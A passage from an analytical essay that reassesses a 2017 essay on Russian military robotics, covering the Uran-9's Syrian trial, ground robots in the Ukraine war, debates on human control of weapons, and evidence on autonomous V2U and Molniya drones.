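- The 30 mm cannon fired late six times and failed completely once.
- The vehicle could fire accurately only when it stood still, because it had no stabilisation, the mechanism that keeps a gun and its sights steady while a vehicle moves.
- The sensors could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away, and one optical station often reported objects that were not there.
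- Rollers and suspension springs proved unreliable, so the vehicle needed frequent repairs in the field.

The short control range undermines the reason for having the robot. At 300 metres the operator is within reach of ordinary machine guns, so the army has used a ten-ton vehicle to move a soldier only a few streets back. The control losses are harder to judge because neither account gives the total hours of operation. Seventeen short interruptions in a month might be tolerable, but two long ones are serious at almost any length of trial, since an armed vehicle can be left standing in a battle for 90 minutes with nobody controlling it.

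Bendett published his reassessment that June. He wrote that faults would not be surprising in a first combat trial, but that the ministry had already been testing the Uran-9 at home. In a publicity video, it fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when stationary, and the test range was an open field unlike a Syrian town. He warned that other Russian robots, including the Soratnik, Vikhr and Nerekhta, might have similar problems outside well-managed ranges. He also compared Russian manufacturers with American ones, which sometimes promote products before they are proven. "Red Robots Rising" had quoted an official's praise of the Nerekhta with little of this skepticism.

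Borisov's account does not directly contradict Bendett's earlier doubt. In the essay, Bendett rejected a claim that Syrian forces had used armed Russian robots, whereas Borisov was describing a Russian test. StateWatch lists the Argo, a wheeled combat robot, as having fought in Syria and repeats media reports about the Platforma-M, but it gives no details of either episode, so both cases remain unsettled.

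Later Russian accounts of the Uran-9 were much more favourable. The military announced that it would acquire the vehicle, and the robot reportedly destroyed enemy units 3 to 5 kilometres away at the Zapad exercise in 2021. That is well beyond the 2 kilometres at which Anisimov said it could identify a target. Better sensors might explain the difference, or the exercise might have been scripted so that the crew knew where the targets were. StateWatch concludes that later work only partly solved the problems. It also reports accusations of embezzlement against the developer of the Uran series and two contractors.

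The Uran-9 has not appeared at the front in Ukraine. In 2021, before the full-scale invasion, Russian analysts warned that artillery would destroy such vehicles in a battle between armoured forces. StateWatch gives two prices for the Uran-9, one of about 30 million roubles and another in the millions of dollars. Even the lower price would buy about 30 chassis of the Kuryer, the robot that Russian forces now use most.

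### The ground robots that reached the front

Anisimov forecast that unmanned systems would be unable to take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until sometime between 2028 and 2033. Until then, he proposed one-time use of ground robots against fixed, well-defended positions, always with soldiers nearby.

By April 2026 StateWatch had identified 32 Russian models and found at least 20 types in combat use against Ukraine. The 32 include the Uran-9, Nerekhta and other pre-war prototypes, and the count of types in combat doesn't show how many of each Russia has sent to the front. The biggest change was in the kind of machine. The Kuryer is a low tracked platform that carries up to 200 kilograms, and its chassis costs about a million roubles, or $11,000. At least 50 Kuryers were in the combat zone by the end of 2024. Belousov, the defence minister, said that troops had received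 "several hundred" ground robots of all types that year, and promised roughly ten times as many for 2025.

Small robots became useful because drones had made it deadly for people to move within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front. Troops still needed water and ammunition brought up and the wounded carried out, and a cheap robot could do some of this without risking a driver. Such a robot may be worth its price even if it survives only a few trips, whereas a Uran-9 would not be.

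The sources disagree about what the Russian robots mostly do. StateWatch puts strikes, reconnaissance and escorting assault groups first. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service finds that ground robots are used mainly for combat support and supply, and are most common in engineering units, which use them to lay and clear mines. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11* likewise reports that Russia has largely confined these robots to support behind the first line.

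The Estonian view is probably closer to the truth. StateWatch's own list gives supply or evacuation as the first purpose of 13 models, including the four most widespread. Nearly all the models it lists mainly for fire support are pre-war designs. StateWatch also relies on media and social networks, which may overrepresent armed robots because they attract more attention than robots that carry supplies.

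Russia has tried armed versions of the Kuryer. In April 2024 Bendett found a soldier's account on Telegram of several Kuryers driving up to Ukrainian trenches, opening fire and causing casualties. Footage from 29 March, possibly of the same attack, shows Ukrainian drones finding and destroying the robots. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* reports that two years later Russian bloggers were showing the Kuryer with an automatic mortar and a North Korean rocket launcher. European Security & Defence's *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (2026) still describes the use of ground robots for fire support as limited and largely experimental.

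Anisimov's forecast therefore holds up fairly well for Russian robots that are supposed to fight like small tanks. His proposal for single-use robots has held up even better. Small machines such as the Lyagushka and the Skorpion-M carry explosives up to a dugout or fortification and blow up with it. In 2019 Bendett had wondered how single use could work with a vehicle as expensive as the Uran-9, but these machines are much cheaper.

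Ukraine's experience is stronger evidence against the forecast. The Insider describes a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun that guarded a village crossroads every day for about six weeks, during which no Russian troops got through. In April 2026, President Zelenskyy reported that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry. These are selected successes, but they suggest that armed robots could be useful sooner than Anisimov thought, at least for an army with good communications.

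Russia's communication links with its robots have become less reliable. StateWatch reports that all the robots at the front are still remote-controlled, although the Impuls-M can drive back to base by itself if it loses its signal. Internal Russian army documents cited by StateWatch praise the steady connection through Starlink, the American satellite internet service. But The Insider reports that the blocking of unregistered Starlink terminals in February 2026 forced most Russian units back to radio, which hills and Ukrainian jamming interrupt. Crews are now trying relay stations, escort drones and fibre-optic cable, which can break.

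By 1 April 2026, open-source counts had recorded the loss of 71 Russian ground robots and 207 Ukrainian ones. The Insider takes the difference as a sign that Ukraine uses them far more, which is plausible, though losses also depend on how well each side protects its machines and who is filming. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, has admitted that Russian use declined after the Starlink cut-off and that robots lose their signal in any low ground. Some operators have to stay close to the machine to control it, much as the Uran-9's operators did in Syria.

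## Artificial intelligence, human control and the essay's use in Washington

"Red Robots Rising" discusses artificial intelligence in about one paragraph near the end and in a few sentences elsewhere. None of these passages describes a Russian machine that was using artificial intelligence in 2017.

### Statements and plans

Bendett relies first on two politicians. Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces who then chaired the defence committee of the upper house of parliament, predicted that artificial intelligence would "replace a soldier on the battlefield and a pilot in an aircraft cockpit". The quotation includes no date or specific aircraft. Putin's remark about ruling the world concerns competition between nations and mentions no weapon. Such statements are good evidence that senior Russians wanted the country to take the technology seriously, but not that Russia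 had a working programme.

The Nerekhta, a ground robot, is a more concrete case. The military had chosen it as a platform for research on artificial intelligence and on cooperation with drones, but Bendett describes no experiments with it. He also reports that undersea swarms were in development, but lists them with Arctic projects such as underwater energy stations, without mentioning artificial intelligence. He connects artificial intelligence with swarms only in his closing pages, where he writes that Russians knew the combination was seen as a force multiplier. He forecasts only that artificial intelligence would be a major research priority.

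### A ban, human control and a manufacturer's promise

Bendett reports that Russia might stay out of efforts to ban autonomous weapons because it saw the use of its forces as a matter of sovereignty. He adds that Russians agreed with other countries that meaningful human control was important. The director of the company that makes the Uran robots had promised that people would make the final decision on when and how to fire.

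These positions can fit together. A government may want people to control its weapons and still refuse a treaty that lets other governments define control. The trouble is that the word "control" covers very different arrangements. Hoadley and Lucas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report for the US Congress, set out three, adapted from a Pentagon directive:

- With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval.
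- With a human on the loop, it carries on under supervision until the operator intervenes.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it or can intervene.

The director was promising a human in the loop. A government that agrees only to "meaningful human control" may have promised less, since it could argue that supervision is enough.

The claim that Russians were in step with other countries is the weakest part of the passage. Bendett quotes no official to support it, only the director, who wanted to prevent "robots rebelling against operators due to programming errors". That is a concern about protecting Russian crews from faulty software, which has little to do with protecting civilians and becomes less pressing as the software improves. A supplier also cannot bind the ministry that buys its robots.

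The essay's "may not" also understates Russia's opposition to a ban. According to Hoadley and Lucas, the Russian delegation had announced at UN talks in November 2017, a month before the essay appeared, that it would not abide by one. In a paper dated 10 November, the delegation argued that the weapons were too complex to define and that restricting the benefits of autonomous technology was "hardly acceptable".

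The Russian position seemed inconsistent to Hoadley and Lucas for another reason. Russian research appeared to favour autonomous weapons, while people in the military and the arms industry had reservations about trusting artificial intelligence with battlefield decisions. Hoadley and Lucas cite Bendett's article in The National Interest for those reservations. The article contains the remark, which he left out of the essay, about the defence establishment's unease.

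Bondarev's prediction and the director's promise are also compatible as long as the radio link works, because a pilot can leave the cockpit and still approve every shot from the ground. If the enemy jams the link, the army needs a machine that either stops firing or continues without approval. Bendett discusses jamming elsewhere but does not apply it to this question. The Uran-9's trial in Syria would soon show how easily an operator can lose control.

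### The essay in a report to Congress

Hoadley and Lucas wrote their April 2018 report for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress and their staff. Kelley Sayler later updated it, and the November 2020 edition is the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020). Each edition has about two pages on Russia, which cite the essay in two footnotes in 2018 and four in 2020. Both editions also give a Russian goal of making 30 percent of military equipment robotic by 2025, but they take it from a Wired article. The essay refers only to a "significant share" in the coming decades.

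| Subject | Bendett's essay | April 2018 edition | November 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Advanced Studies | Gives no founding date | Founded in 2016; cites the essay | Founded "recently"; cites the essay |
| Robotization conference | Annual from 2016 | Annual from 2016; cites the essay | Annual, no starting year; cites the essay |
| Nerekhta as a test bed for artificial intelligence | Included | Cites Defense One | Cites Defense One and the essay |
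| Artificial intelligence and swarms | A research priority; undersea swarms in development | Planned for air, surface and undersea craft, with swarming; cites the essay | Same plan, with swarming already in development; cites the essay |
| Overlapping offices | Could hinder progress | Not in the Russia section | Could hinder progress; cites the essay |
| 30 percent robotic equipment by 2025 | Not included | Cites Wired | Cites Wired |

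Hoadley and Lucas probably took the wrong date for the Foundation from the conference, which they describe in the same sentence. The error is minor, and Sayler removed the year.

The change to the passage on swarms matters more. Bendett had reported undersea swarms in an Arctic context and a Russian lag in aerial ones. The reports to Congress turned this into a military plan to put artificial intelligence into unmanned craft in the air and at sea, and left out the lag. Both editions also misprint the essay's title as "Red Robot Rising" in this footnote, which suggests that nobody went back to the source when updating it.

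In the Congressional Research Service's 2020 edition, Sayler attributes the warning about overlapping offices to "some analysts", but the footnote cites only Bendett. She applies the warning to artificial intelligence institutions, after listing several that the Russian government proposed in March 2018. Bendett's essay came out three months before that list and was about offices that develop and buy military robots, so he cannot have had the newer bodies in mind, though the warning may well apply to them.

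Both editions sent to Congress also repeat Defense One's claim that the Nerekhta had "outperformed" crewed combat vehicles, without mentioning that the official statement limited this to certain parameters.

These pages draw on much more of Bendett's work than the essay. His work appears in four of the 14 footnotes on Russia in 2018 and eight of the 17 in 2020, including two articles he wrote with others. Bondarev's prediction, for example, comes from another Bendett article. A congressional aide could easily have mistaken these footnotes for independent confirmation, though many of them relied on one analyst's reading of Russian announcements.

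The two editions are good evidence that the essay reached the people who brief Congress. But they are versions of one report, and do not by themselves justify calling the essay "much cited". They use the essay for facts about Russia and do not use its advice on proxy wars.

Hoadley and Lucas considered Russia a potentially serious rival that might gain an advantage by being the first to pursue autonomous weapons aggressively. By 2020 the section on Russia began with how far the country lagged behind the United States and China, and it no longer included the point about autonomous weapons.

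### Replacing soldiers

Krystyna Marcinek and Eugeniu Han also made this point in RAND's March 2023 study of Russian robotization. They found that the Russian military wanted unmanned systems to replace soldiers rather than assist them, and judged that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these became technically feasible. Some Russian strategists hoped that cheap robots would make their opponents' expensive weapons a poor investment. Marcinek and Han added that heavy dependence on troops with low morale in Ukraine could make robots even more attractive.

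People can still decide when to fire if a robot replaces a soldier. But a remote-controlled robot needs an operator, and often others to maintain and transport it, so it saves lives more readily than manpower. An army short of people therefore has a reason to want machines that need less supervision.

Bendett returned to the question in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024). He found that Russian military writers expected technology eventually to replace people in military operations, but insisted that people must stay firmly in the loop for the near term. By then Russia had the official policy he had found missing in 2017, a concept for developing and using weapons with artificial intelligence. The defence ministry adopted it in July 2022, and it became public at the United Nations in March 2023.

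Bendett was also more careful about evidence than he had been in the essay. Even after two years of full-scale war, he found it hard to tell whether the ministry had used such weapons in Ukraine. He warned that Russia might take greater risks in deploying artificial intelligence if it believed it was falling behind.

Even if people make the decisions at headquarters, weapons may operate without human control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian commanders keep formal authority, while software processes sensor data and recommends actions. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, the Russian military rates its processing of images and sound at 6 to 9 and its processing of language at 1 to 3. A drone needs to recognise objects in images to find a target, so the technology is most mature where it could replace the operator. Bondar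 notes that a draft law on artificial intelligence, published in March 2026, exempts defence and security, so civilian law is unlikely to restrict military use.

### The V2U

In her April 2026 report for CSIS, Bondar concluded that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. But she found that the much-advertised Orion was essentially a piloted aircraft, and she reported that Ukrainian specialists doubted a Lancet had guided itself in a widely publicised attack on a naval drone. The operator of a standard Molniya also chooses the target, and the drone's camera and software then hold it on course if the link fails.

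The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. The later drones could fly low without satellite navigation, using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. It reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for detecting objects in images.

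The lack of a link to an operator is strong evidence that nobody steered these drones in flight, but it does not show that they chose their own targets, because a missile can fly to a preset point without an operator. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that in the 1980s American Tomahawk missiles already navigated by matching images of the ground. The computer and neural network enable the V2U to choose a target, but only its behaviour can provide evidence that it did.

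In Bondar's main example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She interprets this as a decision by the group. But drones intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. The evidence that V2Us chose a target and the evidence that they had no operator come from different versions of the drone. It is fair to call the conclusion "likely", but a similar attack by the later version would make the case much stronger.

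Bondar is more tentative about swarming. V2U drones have distinctive wing markings and fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights. She infers from this that they may recognise one another by camera and coordinate without radio.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Bondar writes that Russia kept developing its use of the V2U despite civilian casualties, but she does not say how many people were killed or injured. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates the first documented deaths from an AI-controlled drone to 6 July 2026. The accounts could both be right if the V2U's earlier victims survived, or if investigators could not establish how those drones had picked their targets. The drone in July was a version of the Molniya, so its victims should not be counted among the V2U's.

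That attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which The New York Times obtained from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for a link to an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could examine stored images of the terrain and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the Nvidia computer is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

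This is more direct evidence of target selection than anything published about the V2U, though it comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

People had still made part of the decision. According to Meduza, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks what to hit there, such as a propane tank. Under the Pentagon definitions that Hoadley and Lucas reproduce, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. If the target was the petrol station, the drone chose only the point of impact and arguably fits that category. If the target was the tank, the drone selected it and was an autonomous weapon. On either reading, no human was in the loop to call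 off the attack when people appeared at the pumps.

### How far the judgement is accepted

Writers disagree somewhat about how autonomous Russia's drones already are. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the July attack may be the first in which a Russian drone relied entirely on its own computer to target and detonate. If he is right, the V2U had not done this before. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes both armies as using semi-autonomous drones and racing towards full autonomy. She considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. Her view is compatible with a few experimental attacks by such drones, but is more cautious than Bondar's about what Russia has already put into service.

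Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who now advises President Zelenskyy, holds a view closer to Bondar's. In September 2026 the Russian state outlet RT quoted him as saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field and that its autonomous drones were the V2U and a new Molniya. He also said Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon. RT had an obvious interest in publicising a Ukrainian admission of weakness, but Beskrestnov had little reason to flatter Russia. Ukraine is developing the same technology. Meduza reports that its forces are testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, with no deaths reported so far.

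Russian officials have also become more open about the aim. In August 2026 Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister, said that the military was paying special attention to modules with artificial intelligence that find and strike targets by themselves, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He had just mentioned interceptor drones, so he may have meant machines that attack other drones, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Sputnik's brief report does not specify whether a person must still approve the strike, as the maker of the Uran robots promised in 2017.
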